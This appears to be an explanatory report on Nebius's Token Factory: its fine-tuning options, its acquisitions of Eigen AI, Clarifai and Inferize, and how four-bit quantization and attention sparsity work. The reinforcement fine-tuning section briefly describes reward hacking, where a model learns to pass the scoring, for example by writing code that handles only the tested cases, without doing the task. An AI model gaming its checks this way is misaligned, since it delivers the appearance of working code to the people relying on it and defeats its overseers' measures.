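The quality of the examples also matters. The question in the printed example is what section 4 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires of employers. The answer describes a duty to keep premises safe but omits that section 4 protects people who are not the duty-holder's employees. A model that learned such answers perfectly would repeat the omission.

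Lamba's estimate of running costs is also out of date. Lamba estimated about $2.50 to $3.60 a month for 500 questions a day, assuming Nebius would host the adapter and charge by the token. A dedicated endpoint needs at least one GPU, which costs $1,793 for 30 days at Lamba's price of $2.49 an hour for a rented H100. That is about 500 times the higher estimate. Nebius may charge a different rate for endpoints, but a small law firm would now do better to put the relevant legislation in the prompt of a shared model.

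### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can perform nearly as well as the teacher on a narrow task and cost much less to run. However, it is usually weaker outside that task and reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

In the simplest version, the teacher model answers a large set of prompts and the student model is trained on the answers through supervised fine-tuning. A richer version also uses the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative words at each step. If the teacher gave two words nearly equal probability, the student learns to do the same, instead of learning that one is right and the other wrong.

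Nebius (2025) advertised distilling large models "into fast students" in its post-training roadmap from the end of 2025, and later promised on a product page to "compress large models into faster, leaner versions". But its documentation index of May 2026 has no page on distillation, and the post-training overview of November doesn't mention it. Customers can still generate a large model's outputs with batch inference and fine-tune a smaller model on them by hand, since Data Lab datasets work for both steps. The fine-tuning formats have no place for the large model's probabilities, so customers can't train the smaller model on those.

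The teacher's answers are cheap. At the January 2026 prices for Qwen3-235B Instruct, with the 50% discount for batch work, 10,000 answers would cost $2 if each prompt and each answer had 500 tokens. Checking the answers would cost far more, as would running the student on its own GPUs.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy good answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning only requires a way to score the model's own answers. This makes it useful when checking an answer is easier than writing one. The model tries each task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a coding model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so it reinforces each success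 with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of −0.25.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to run than supervised fine-tuning. It takes a lot of inference to generate the attempts that are scored, and the model may learn to score well without doing the job, for example by writing code that only handles the cases in the tests. Somebody has to watch for this and fix the scoring.

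Cosine, which makes a coding agent, used both methods with Nebius on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Nebius says this made the agent as good as OpenAI's o3 at software engineering tasks, and that one of Europe's largest financial institutions now uses the agent. The comparison is with a model that is now old, and it is hard to assess because Nebius doesn't name the test or give the score, the amount of data, the cost or the models' performance before training.

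Most customers cannot do on their own what Cosine did. On 23 November 2026, Nebius still listed reinforcement fine-tuning as "upcoming" and offered it only on request, as a limited professional service. Together AI advertises supervised and reinforcement training through *Together Post-Training*, where customers write the training procedure and Together runs the hardware.

### The roadmap, and what Eigen brings

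A year after Nebius published its roadmap, most of it was available, though not all in the form the company had described.

| Promised at the end of 2025 | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training data from logs and user feedback | Available in Data Lab, but the documented log fields include no user ratings |
| Supervised fine-tuning across many machines | Available |
| Training a custom draft model for speculative decoding | Available, after a private beta |
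| Reinforcement fine-tuning | On request only |
| Distillation | Possible by hand, with no documented tool |

The fine-tuning service runs on Papyrax, Nebius' own software for spreading a training job across many GPUs. Nebius said Papyrax was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than open-source alternatives in internal tests, and promised a full benchmark within weeks. For customers who pay by the token, the extra speed would mainly mean a shorter wait.

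Eigen AI's platform fine-tunes models with LoRA, and its Eigen Data product makes it faster to assemble training datasets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026). SiliconANGLE also reported that Nebius would particularly emphasize Eigen's post-training features when it built the technology into Token Factory.

That emphasis is a little surprising, because Nebius already had much of this. It had offered LoRA, a published method that anyone can use with free software, since AI Studio. Its own AI R&D team was using research to improve the fine-tuning service. Data Lab was in the documentation by 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the purchase closed, and Nebius' *Overview* of 31 May included custom draft models.

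Data Lab mostly helps customers find and filter the examples they already have, so Eigen Data may fill a gap if it helps write or correct examples. SiliconANGLE's description is too short to tell whether it does. Eigen's experience with compression could also be useful during training. Compressing a model after fine-tuning can undo some of what it learned. One remedy, quantization-aware training, simulates the compression during training so that the model adapts to it. Nebius' roadmap listed this technique as a future extension of Papyrax.

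## What did Nebius say it would add from Eigen AI, and what has followed?

Eigen AI was a California start-up of about 20 people when Nebius agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026). It reworked other companies' open-weight models to run faster on the same GPUs. It also sold access to them, which made it both a partner and a small rival of Token Factory.

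In its 1 May release, Nebius (2026) introduced three of Eigen's founders mainly through their research. Ryan Hanrui Wang, the chief executive, and Wei-Chen Wang came from Song Han's HAN Lab at MIT, which works on making AI models cheaper to run. Ryan Wang is known for SpAtten, a design that speeds up attention by skipping the tokens that matter least. Wei-Chen Wang co-wrote the paper on AWQ, a method for storing each of a model's weights in four bits. The paper won a best paper award at the MLSys conference in 2024. Di Jin, who earned a doctorate at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, worked on the post-training of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4.

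Nebius calls AWQ the standard for running four-bit models in production. AWQ and SpAtten are both published, so Nebius could have used them without buying Eigen. Eigen's own code and its team's experience of applying such methods to each new model were not publicly available.

### The partnership before the purchase

Token Factory was already offering models that Eigen had worked on. Nebius said in an early 2026 partnership announcement that the two companies were developing optimized versions of DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-OSS, Kimi, Llama, MiniMax and Qwen models. Eigen compressed the models and improved the software that runs them. Nebius supplied the GPUs, the endpoints and the fine-tuning tools. Customers could pay by the token to use the optimized models or have Nebius run them as a managed deployment.

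According to the announcement, Eigen's own versions of models ranked first for output speed in 23 listings on Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, as of 13 March. Nebius also named two models that combined Eigen's software with its own infrastructure, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 Coder 480B, and said they had consistently ranked in the top three. Token Factory may therefore still have had something to gain from Eigen, though Nebius may also have been giving up some output speed for higher throughput.

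One of the two examples, Qwen3 Coder 480B, was among the models Nebius withdrew from its shared service on 13 April, a month after those rankings. If work on a particular model can lose its value that quickly, a team that can repeat the work on the next model is worth more than a licence to the finished versions.

### What Nebius promised in May

Nebius said that after the purchase closed it would integrate Eigen's inference optimization layer and post-training optimization layer "directly into Nebius Token Factory". The first is software that makes a finished model run faster and more cheaply. The second deals with adapting a model before it goes into use. Eigen's founders would also set up an engineering and research office for Nebius in the San Francisco Bay Area.

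Nebius said customers would get into production faster, adopt new models sooner and have "significantly better unit economics", meaning a lower cost per unit of useful output. It also promised higher throughput and a lower cost per inference without extra engineering work by customers. Eigen's existing customers would gain access to Nebius' data centres and platform.

In the release, Nebius said Eigen could already optimize nine model families, from fine-tuning through to production. These were the seven from the partnership, plus Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Nebius did not promise that Token Factory would offer all nine, or that customers could train them all there.

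Nebius set no date for any of this beyond "following close", and no target for speed, throughput or cost. It didn't say whether the improvements would reach shared endpoints, dedicated endpoints or both, or whether they would apply to models that customers had fine-tuned. It also didn't commit to lower prices. If Eigen's software lets a GPU produce 30% more tokens, Nebius can charge less per token, keep the savings or do some of each. "Better unit economics" for customers implies that they would get some of the savings, but Nebius didn't say how much.

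The promises are hard to break because a small improvement to a few popular models would satisfy most of the wording. Nebius also gave investors the usual warning that it might fail to integrate the team or achieve the expected benefits.

### The price and the closing

Nebius agreed to pay about $643 million for Eigen AI, or roughly $32 million per Eigen employee. The price consists of about $98 million in cash and 3.8 million Nebius Class A shares, a split that 24/7 Wall St. also reports. Nebius valued the shares at their 30-day average price, which works out to about $143 each.

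The sellers may have received much more. Chief financial officer Dado Alonso said on the August earnings call that Nebius sold 12.7 million shares in the second quarter at an average of $224, according to the AI-translated transcript in Zhitongcaijing's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. At that price, the 3.8 million shares in the Eigen deal would be worth about $850 million, and the whole deal about $950 million. The actual value depends on the share price on the day of closing and on adjustments that Nebius mentioned but did not specify.

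The purchase closed on 10 June 2026, forty days after the agreement, once regulators had approved it. Nebius (2026) announced the closing on 16 June in a two-paragraph statement with no new details about the integration.

Nebius's accounts suggest that little of the value it acquired lies in assets it could list separately. In its second-quarter results, Nebius (2026) reported $605.6 million of goodwill at the end of June, up from zero six months earlier. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that the buyer can't assign to identifiable assets such as software, patents or customer contracts. Identifiable intangible assets rose by only $64 million over the same period. These figures cover every company Nebius bought in the half-year, including the search start-up Tavily, so they don't isolate Eigen. But accounting rules include the value of a skilled workforce in goodwill, so one would expect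 a high figure after the purchase of a team of 20 specialists.

Such a purchase is only worth the money if the specialists stay. Nebius' share-based pay for product development rose from $11.7 million in the first quarter to $84.5 million in the second. Some of the increase may be stock that Eigen's employees receive only if they stay, which accountants would treat as pay rather than part of the purchase price. This is a guess, because Nebius also hired many other engineers in those months.

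### Why Nebius wanted it

Nebius was short of GPUs. Chernin said in the May release that the whole industry was short of capacity, and Alonso told investors in August that Nebius had again sold all its capacity. Nebius could build more data centres, which takes years, or get more tokens from the chips it already had.

If Eigen's software raised output per GPU by 20%, Nebius would have to run it on about $3.2 billion worth of equipment to save as much on hardware as the $643 million Eigen cost. If the software doubled output, $643 million worth of equipment would be enough. Nebius had $13 billion of property and equipment at the end of June, some of it still under construction, but it doesn't say how much of this serves Token Factory. Depending on that amount, the purchase could be a bargain or a large overpayment.

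Token Factory also competes for GPUs with customers who rent Nebius's hardware directly, and the prices those customers pay have been rising. In the third quarter, contracts that met the company's criteria were worth over $25 million a year per megawatt, according to ServerNews. In August, chief executive Arkady Volozh described negotiations for short contracts at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt. Nebius gives up money by running models on its chips unless Token Factory earns at least as much from them as renting them out would, and more efficient software increases what Token Factory can earn.

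Nebius gave a broader argument in Nebius' *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer*, a post from the middle of May. It expects inference to grow with every new user and every new product, while access to GPUs alone will no longer be enough to win customers. It also said it could not develop every part of the software quickly enough by itself, so it would buy teams that had already spent years on the harder parts. The post divides inference into three layers:

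| Layer | What it involves | Where Nebius got the expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Data centres, GPUs, networks and storage | Its own engineers |
| Model and runtime | Compressing models and making them run faster without losing quality | Eigen AI |
| System | Serving, routing requests, managing machines and monitoring | Clarifai |

### Clarifai

Clarifai is an American AI company that began in image recognition and later developed software for running models on many kinds of hardware. On 12 May, eleven days after the Eigen agreement, Nebius (2026) said that Clarifai's core engineers and researchers would join Nebius. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, became Nebius' senior vice president for research.

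Nebius acquired Clarifai's patents on inference and on compute orchestration (deciding which machines run which jobs), but not the company itself. It also took a perpetual licence to Clarifai's current inference software. The licence is non-exclusive, so Clarifai can let others use the same code. It excludes the older image-recognition models and everything connected with Clarifai's work for the US government and military. Neither company disclosed the price.

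Eigen's work and Clarifai's are less clearly separated than the table suggests. In the partnership announcement, Nebius also credited Eigen with work on "the systems layer", including continuous batching, which adds new requests to a batch as others finish. Eigen's software probably manages how each server's group of GPUs processes its requests, while Clarifai's routes requests among the groups. A customer would notice a weakness in either, since even a very fast model responds slowly if requests wait for an overloaded machine while another is idle.

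Clarifai also has experience with installations on customers' own premises, including some with no connection to outside networks. Nebius wrote that this "expands what Token Factory can become". An on-premises version of Token Factory would matter to a bank or hospital that can't send documents to Nebius' data centres, but Nebius didn't announce one.

### An outside view

Larbi Belkhit, an analyst at the market research firm ABI Research, thought the two deals made sense together. *Nebius Strengthens Its Token Factory with Eigen AI and Clarifai* (Belkhit, 2026), published on 21 May, argues that cloud companies are buying inference firms more for their people than for their technology. If every provider can download the same open models, a provider can stand out by running them better, and few engineers are good at this.

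Belkhit also pointed out that most GPU clusters are not fully used because traffic comes in bursts. Programmers, for example, send most of their requests during working hours. Better use of existing chips would let Nebius serve more customers without waiting for new ones. These savings are separate from Eigen's, because making a model faster doesn't help when nobody is using it.

Nebius is one of the "neoclouds", young cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. Many of the others rent out hardware and leave inference to other firms. Belkhit saw Nebius moving toward the model of Amazon and Microsoft, which control more of the software, and expected other neoclouds to buy inference specialists too. The larger companies may prefer to offer such specialists' services through their own platforms, as Microsoft does with Fireworks AI.

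Belkhit recommended that Nebius publish research, demonstrate its performance in benchmarks and send engineers to work directly with customers. He also thought cloud providers should tell customers more clearly how they serve models and what speed and reliability to expect. Token Factory's terms forbid customers to benchmark the service, which fits poorly with this advice. His assessment is useful on the strategy, but he made it before the purchase closed, so it has no evidence on how the integration went.

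### Inferize and the problem of cold starts

On 1 October Nebius bought another inference company, Inferize, which had 17 employees in Tel Aviv. Inferize was ten months old and had not launched a product, according to Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026). It had built a working prototype in its first three months. Nebius didn't disclose the price, but Globes' sources put it between $100 million and $130 million. That is about $6 million to $8 million per employee, much less than the per-employee price for Eigen.

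Inferize works on cold starts. When a service adds a replica, the new GPUs can't serve requests until they have loaded the model into memory. If storage delivers 5 gigabytes per second, the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B would take 28 seconds to load, and a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take more than three minutes. The server then needs more time to prepare its software. If traffic has doubled in the meantime, users wait or get errors. To avoid this, operators keep spare replicas running and pay for those GPUs even when they are idle.

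Scott (2026) explains in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Acquires Inferize To Boost AI Inference Platform Capabilities* that the same delay occurs during reinforcement learning. Each round of training changes the weights, and the servers that generate the model's next attempts have to load the new version before continuing. Faster loading could therefore make reinforcement fine-tuning cheaper, if Nebius ever offers it to customers without requiring a special request.

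Token Factory's current customers would benefit mainly from better autoscaling. A company might keep two replicas running instead of four if it could trust the others to start within seconds. Nebius would also gain, because it doesn't charge for a new dedicated endpoint while the GPUs load the model.

But faster loading can't help when other customers have already taken every GPU in the shared pool. Inferize's technology may ease such shortages a little by letting everyone keep fewer spare machines.

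Nebius's announcement (2026) presented the purchase as a way to launch and scale large models faster and make better use of capacity. Telecompaper's *Nebius acquires Israeli start-up Inferize* reports that Danila Shtan, the chief technology officer, emphasized the team's experience with GPU systems. Neither account gives a loading time for Inferize's prototype, so it is hard to judge how much the prototype would improve on what Token Factory has.

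### NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX

Nebius has also announced that Token Factory will use NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips designed to generate tokens very quickly. Nebius describes itself as the first AI cloud to adopt the rack, which works with NVIDIA's next generation of GPU systems, Vera Rubin NVL72.

The rack speeds up decode by holding weights in memory on Groq's processors, whereas a GPU fetches them from memory chips beside the processor. On-processor memory is much faster but takes up a lot of space, so a whole rack has only 128 gigabytes of it. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 4 31B takes 62 gigabytes and fits, but Llama 3 70B is too large.

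Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 output tokens per second for a single user on Gemma 4 31B. Without compression or speculative decoding, the GPUs in the first section's example, which together read 10 terabytes per second, could generate at most about 160 tokens per second on this model. An agent that calls a model dozens of times in a row, waiting for each answer before making the next call, could finish much sooner on the faster hardware.

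Nebius presents the 3,400 figure as a test of NVIDIA's hardware, not of an endpoint that Token Factory customers can use. Its announcement says the racks "will run" on the platform, supporting only some models at first, but gives no starting date or price. It also says existing customers will only need to choose a different model to use the new chips.

Andrey Korolenko, Nebius' chief product and infrastructure officer, said in August that the company expected to start deploying Vera Rubin GPUs at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Groq 3 LPX is an extension of the Vera Rubin system, so Nebius probably can't carry out its plan to offer it on Token Factory before then.

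### What has arrived since June

Nebius gave its fullest account of the integration on its 12 August earnings call, two months after the purchase closed. Chernin said the Eigen and Clarifai teams were now fully part of Token Factory and had started to deliver features from its product roadmap. He did not name a feature that came from Eigen or say which models Eigen's software was running.

He did describe two changes that match the promises from May. He said Token Factory could now offer major open models on the day of their release and then measurably improve their performance. His examples of recent releases were Nemotron Ultra, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, a new DeepSeek Flash and MiniMax 3, all within about four weeks, and Nemotron Lightning on the day of the call. He also cited independent test results for GLM 5.2.

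Supporting so many models in a month helps customers, and new designs often need new GPU code before they run well. It is less clear how much Eigen contributed, because Chernin did not compare this pace with how long Token Factory took to add models before the purchase. Launch-day support also depends on developers sharing their models with cloud companies in advance, which has more to do with business relationships than with optimization.

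In October, Globes and Scott went a little further than Chernin, writing that Nebius had integrated Eigen's technology into Token Factory. Scott specified that it covered models, kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) and whole systems. Neither mentioned a particular feature or measured a gain, so they add little to the evidence from August.

The table compares the announcements with what Nebius has reported since.

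| Announcement | What is on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen's inference optimization in Token Factory | Optimized models from the partnership; Chernin's statement in August that the team was delivering features | The names of the features and the models that use them |
| Eigen's post-training optimization in Token Factory | The same general statement | A training tool or improvement credited to Eigen |
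| Faster adoption of new models | Six recent releases that Chernin named in August | The usual delay before the purchase |
| Better unit economics for customers | A general claim | Cost or throughput before and after |
| Clarifai's serving and orchestration technology | The team's arrival and Chernin's statement | The parts of Token Factory that use it |
| Faster starts with Inferize | The purchase on 1 October | Loading times and a date for customers |
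| Groq 3 LPX | The announcement | A starting date and a price |

Post-training has had the least visible progress so far. In late November Nebius still offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on request, and its list of models for fine-tuning did not include DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi, although Nebius had named all three in May as families that Eigen could handle. Eigen's team may have improved the training software in ways that customers can't see, or may have worked on inference first because more customers use it.

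Eigen's contribution would be difficult to measure even with better data. The partnership had already brought some of Eigen's work to Token Factory by March, so a comparison of the service before and after 10 June would miss those gains. Nebius's own optimization researchers and Clarifai's team, which arrived at about the same time, could also account for some of any improvement. The fairest test would compare throughput with and without Eigen's software, running the same model on the same GPUs at the same quality.

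Revenue doesn't settle the question either. Alonso named Token Factory among several reasons for growth in the second quarter, including new data centre capacity, fuller use of existing capacity and recent acquisitions. Alonso also said Token Factory had begun to contribute to profit, but gave no amount. Nebius's results release combines Token Factory with the rest of its AI cloud, as do the third-quarter figures that Yicai reports.

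There are some signs of demand for Token Factory. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer, said one customer with a GPU contract of around $1 billion was also exploring it, and Nebius runs its own infrastructure assistant, Echo, on an open model on the platform. Alonso expects inference and agent services to bring in a growing share of revenue at higher margins. If that share becomes large enough for Nebius to report separately, investors will be able to see whether Token Factory is growing faster than the rental business, but they will still have to estimate how much of the growth is due to Eigen.

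## How does Eigen AI's approach make a model smaller and cheaper to run?

When Nebius announced its partnership with Eigen AI, it listed four techniques that Eigen applies to the models themselves: post-training quantization, quantization-aware training, KV-cache optimization and "multi-granular sparsity". Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Engineers can do this to a finished model (post-training quantization) or prepare the model for it with extra training (quantization-aware training). KV-cache optimization reduces the memory used by stored keys and values. Sparsity means skipping work that hardly affects the answer, and "multi-granular" probably means skipping pieces of different sizes, such as single tokens and whole attention heads.

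Since Eigen's production code isn't public, its founders' papers and newer research by others are the best guide to how these techniques work. How Eigen combines them on a particular model has to be inferred. One of the few specific reports comes from the certification company AI CERTs, a weak source. According to its article, Eigen tunes its software for NVFP4, a four-bit number format that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs process directly, and used it to reach more than 500 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni model.

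### Rounding to four bits

Open models often store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different codes. Four bits allow 16. To quantize a group of weights, the software chooses a step size, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to a whole number. It then stores the whole numbers and a single copy of the step size. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write this as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

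Here N is the number of bits, and Δ is the step size, or scale factor. Suppose a group contains the four weights in the table. The largest has a magnitude of 0.80, so with four bits the step size is 0.80 / 8 = 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
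| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its group much less precise. If the first weight were −8.0, the step would be 1 and the other three would all round to zero. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 128, and gives each group its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

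Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks the weights of a 70-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) from 140 gigabytes to about 35. A GPU with a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200, takes 29 milliseconds to read the 16-bit weights once and 7.3 to read the four-bit weights. The maximum decode speed for a single user therefore rises from about 34 to about 137 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the GPU also has to read the KV cache and do other work.

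This fourfold gain shrinks when many people use the model at once. On the chip in the earlier batching example, arithmetic became the bottleneck at about 250 users. If the GPU stores weights in four bits but converts them back to 16 before multiplying, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 62 users, because each byte the GPU fetches contains four times as many weights. The speed advantage declines above 62 users and disappears at about 250. The smaller weights still leave 105 gigabytes free for more users' caches, which may matter more to a busy service than single-user speed. To speed up the arithmetic as well, the GPU has to multiply four-bit numbers directly, which requires also rounding the activations, the intermediate results that the model multiplies by its weights.

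### Protecting the weights that matter

Co-founder Wei-Chen Wang helped develop activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ), which quantizes only the weights. Lin and colleagues designed it for laptops and other small devices with one user, where the full fourfold gain is available.

They started by observing that a small fraction of the weights matters far more than the rest. In one experiment they rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to three bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54. They then left 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply one activation. Choosing this 1% at random didn't help (24.23), and choosing the channels with the largest weights barely did (22.37). Choosing the channels with the largest activations brought perplexity down to 11.39, close to the original.

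The model multiplies each weight's rounding error by an activation, so an error of 0.04 changes the result by 0.004 if the activation is 0.1, but by 4 if the activation is 100.

Mixing 16-bit and three-bit weights in one matrix makes the GPU code awkward and slow, so AWQ protects the important channels in another way. It multiplies their weights by a number s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s. Without rounding this would change nothing, since (w × s) × (x / s) = w × x. With rounding, the average error in the stored number stays about the same, but the model now multiplies it by a smaller activation. The new error, as a fraction of the old one, is on average

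(Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / s)

where Δ′ is the step size after the change. Doubling one weight rarely makes it the largest in its group, so Δ′ usually equals Δ and the error is about half as large. In the table above, the weight 0.04 would become 0.08, round to 0.1 and count as 0.05 after the division, an error of 0.01 instead of 0.04. Not every weight gains this much, and some gain nothing.

If s is too large, the enlarged weights set the step size and every other weight in the group gets coarser rounding. On OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 11.92 at s = 2 to 12.36 at s = 4. AWQ therefore tests different values of s in each layer. It measures the average size of each channel's activations on a small sample of text and raises it to a power between 0 and 1 to get s. It tries 20 powers and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. The model needs no further training, and the software can usually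 merge the division into the preceding operation.

At four bits, AWQ improves on plain rounding only slightly in perplexity, but by more on a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 4.88 at 16 bits, 4.98 with plain rounding and 4.97 with AWQ. It solved 26.2% of the problems at 16 bits, 21.2% with plain rounding and 25.3% with AWQ. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how rounding affects tasks where one wrong number makes the answer wrong.

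AWQ also depends less on the sample text than GPTQ, its main rival at the time. When Lin and colleagues took the sample from medical abstracts and tested on company emails, or the reverse, perplexity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. This helps a service that can't predict what its customers will send. In their tests, AWQ models also ran more than three times as fast as 16-bit models on Hugging Face's software, though some of the gain came from merging GPU operations.

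### Four-bit floating point

AWQ dates from 2023 and requires the GPU to convert four-bit integers back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply four-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) directly. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports that running these Kimi models on the same Blackwell chip costs well under half as much per token with NVFP4, NVIDIA's FP4 format, as with four-bit integers. Nebius's description of AWQ as the standard for four-bit serving was therefore probably a little out of date by May 2026.

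FP4 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. AWQ's trick should help less with this format because enlarging a weight can move it into the range of larger values, which are further apart.

As with integers, a scale fits the grid to each block of numbers. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main formats. MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a finer eight-bit scale and adds another scale for the whole matrix. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5.

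Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. The ideal scale would be 0.15, because 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The nearest scales MXFP4 allows are 0.125, which cuts the 0.9 down to 0.75, and 0.25, which leaves gaps of 0.125 between the smallest values. NVFP4 allows seven more scales between those two, including one of about 0.156, which covers the 0.9 and narrows the smallest gaps to 0.078.

Even NVFP4 is coarse near the top of its grid, which has no value between 4 and 6. A number five-sixths as large as the largest in its block would fall halfway between them, and rounding it would create an error of 17% of the largest number. *Four Over Six* (2025) proposes mapping the largest number in some blocks to 4 instead of 6, which would halve the error in this example, and reports that the change takes little extra computation.

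The choice of scales can matter as much as the format. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), standard MXFP4 was 10% less accurate than NVFP4 on average, and two changes to the scaling cut the gap to less than 1%. However, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) found that giving MXFP4 a matrix-wide scale like NVFP4's usually lowered its accuracy. Experience with such details may be a large part of what Nebius bought.

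### How much accuracy four bits cost

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models and tests several sizes after quantization. The table shows some of its results alongside those Huang and colleagues report for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 results compare four bits with eight, while the K2-Horizon results compare four with 16. Q4_K_M is a four-bit integer format common on personal computers.

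| Model | Four-bit format | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | NVFP4 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85 to 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | NVFP4 | Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 81 to 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | NVFP4 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 89 to 91 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | NVFP4 | Average of short-context tests | −0.6 points |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion | NVFP4 | Average of short-context tests | −1.1 points |
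| K2-Horizon, 3.7 billion | Q4_K_M | Average of short-context tests | −6.9 points |

Large models' scores fall only slightly on these tests, even when the models have to reason at length. *K2-Horizon* attributes the loss in its largest model to rounding the activations, because keeping them at eight or 16 bits removed it. This explanation is plausible but not certain. The version with 16-bit activations scored 0.75 points above the unquantized model, and the four-bit version scored about as far below it, so both differences could be chance.

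Long documents are a bigger concern. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, including on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. Eight-bit versions lost about 0.8% of their accuracy on average. Four-bit versions lost much more, up to 59%, and results varied widely by model, task and method. AWQ was one of the three four-bit methods tested.

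NVFP4 wasn't, so newer models may do better. But the results in the table don't settle this, and *K2-Horizon* warns that its short tests don't establish accuracy on the longest inputs the models accept. A law firm that plans to give a four-bit model whole contracts should first test it on documents of that length.

### Training the model to tolerate rounding

NVIDIA advises most teams to start with post-training quantization, which is quick and needs only a small sample of data. If the result isn't good enough, the next step is quantization-aware training.

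In this kind of training, the software keeps a precise copy of the weights but uses a version rounded to four bits each time the model processes an example. It measures the loss of the rounded model and adjusts the precise copy. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Training software usually solves this by ignoring the rounding when it calculates the direction of the update. Over many updates, the model moves toward weights that still work well after rounding. At the end, the software saves the rounded weights and discards the precise copy.

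In a variant called quantization-aware distillation, the original model acts as the teacher and the rounded model is trained to reproduce its outputs. NVIDIA's *How Quantization Aware Training Enables Low-Precision Accuracy Recovery* recommends both methods when rounding a finished model reduces its accuracy too much.

In 2023 Lin and colleagues considered quantization-aware training too expensive for large language models, but developers have since used it on some of the largest. OpenAI trained the experts of its GPT-OSS models, which hold over 90% of the parameters, to work in MXFP4, so the 120-billion-parameter version fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. DeepSeek did something similar with the experts of DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, has used the method with four-bit integers in reinforcement learning. Its *Squeezing 1TB Model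 Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) reports that one server could then generate the practice attempts of a model of about a terabyte, which otherwise takes several connected servers.

Eigen has less to compress in models already released in four-bit form. Free compressed versions of other models can appear almost immediately. LMSYS released a four-bit (NVFP4) version of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 on the day the model came out, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026).

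Fine-tuned models are a better opportunity. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) points out that most published recipes for fine-tuning GPT-OSS convert it to 16 bits, which gives up its savings in memory and time. Token Factory also converts it. Quantization-aware fine-tuning would solve this, and Eigen's engineers know the technique, but Nebius has not announced it as an option.

### Skipping tokens and heads

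Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, while sparsity leaves some numbers out. *SpAtten*, co-written by Eigen's chief executive, Ryan Wang, applies sparsity to attention. Wang, Zhang and Han (2020) reasoned that many words in human language add little to the meaning, so a model could drop them partway through its calculation.

SpAtten adds up the attention weights that each token has received from all heads and layers so far. In a film review, many tokens attend to the word "fun", so it gets a high total, while an article or preposition may get a low one. SpAtten then removes the tokens with the lowest totals, and all later layers skip them. It removes more tokens with each layer, but keeps them all for roughly the first 15% of layers because the totals aren't yet reliable.

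SpAtten removes attention heads in a similar way. It adds up the absolute values of each head's outputs and drops the heads with the lowest totals, since a head with small outputs should have little influence on the next step.

SpAtten also reduces memory traffic by first reading only the leading bits of each number. If one token dominates the resulting attention weights, a small error hardly changes them. An error in one token's score changes the weights by an amount proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is that token's weight, and this is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If no token's weight exceeds a threshold, typically 0.1, SpAtten reads the remaining bits and recalculates. Only 5.9% of inputs needed this second pass.

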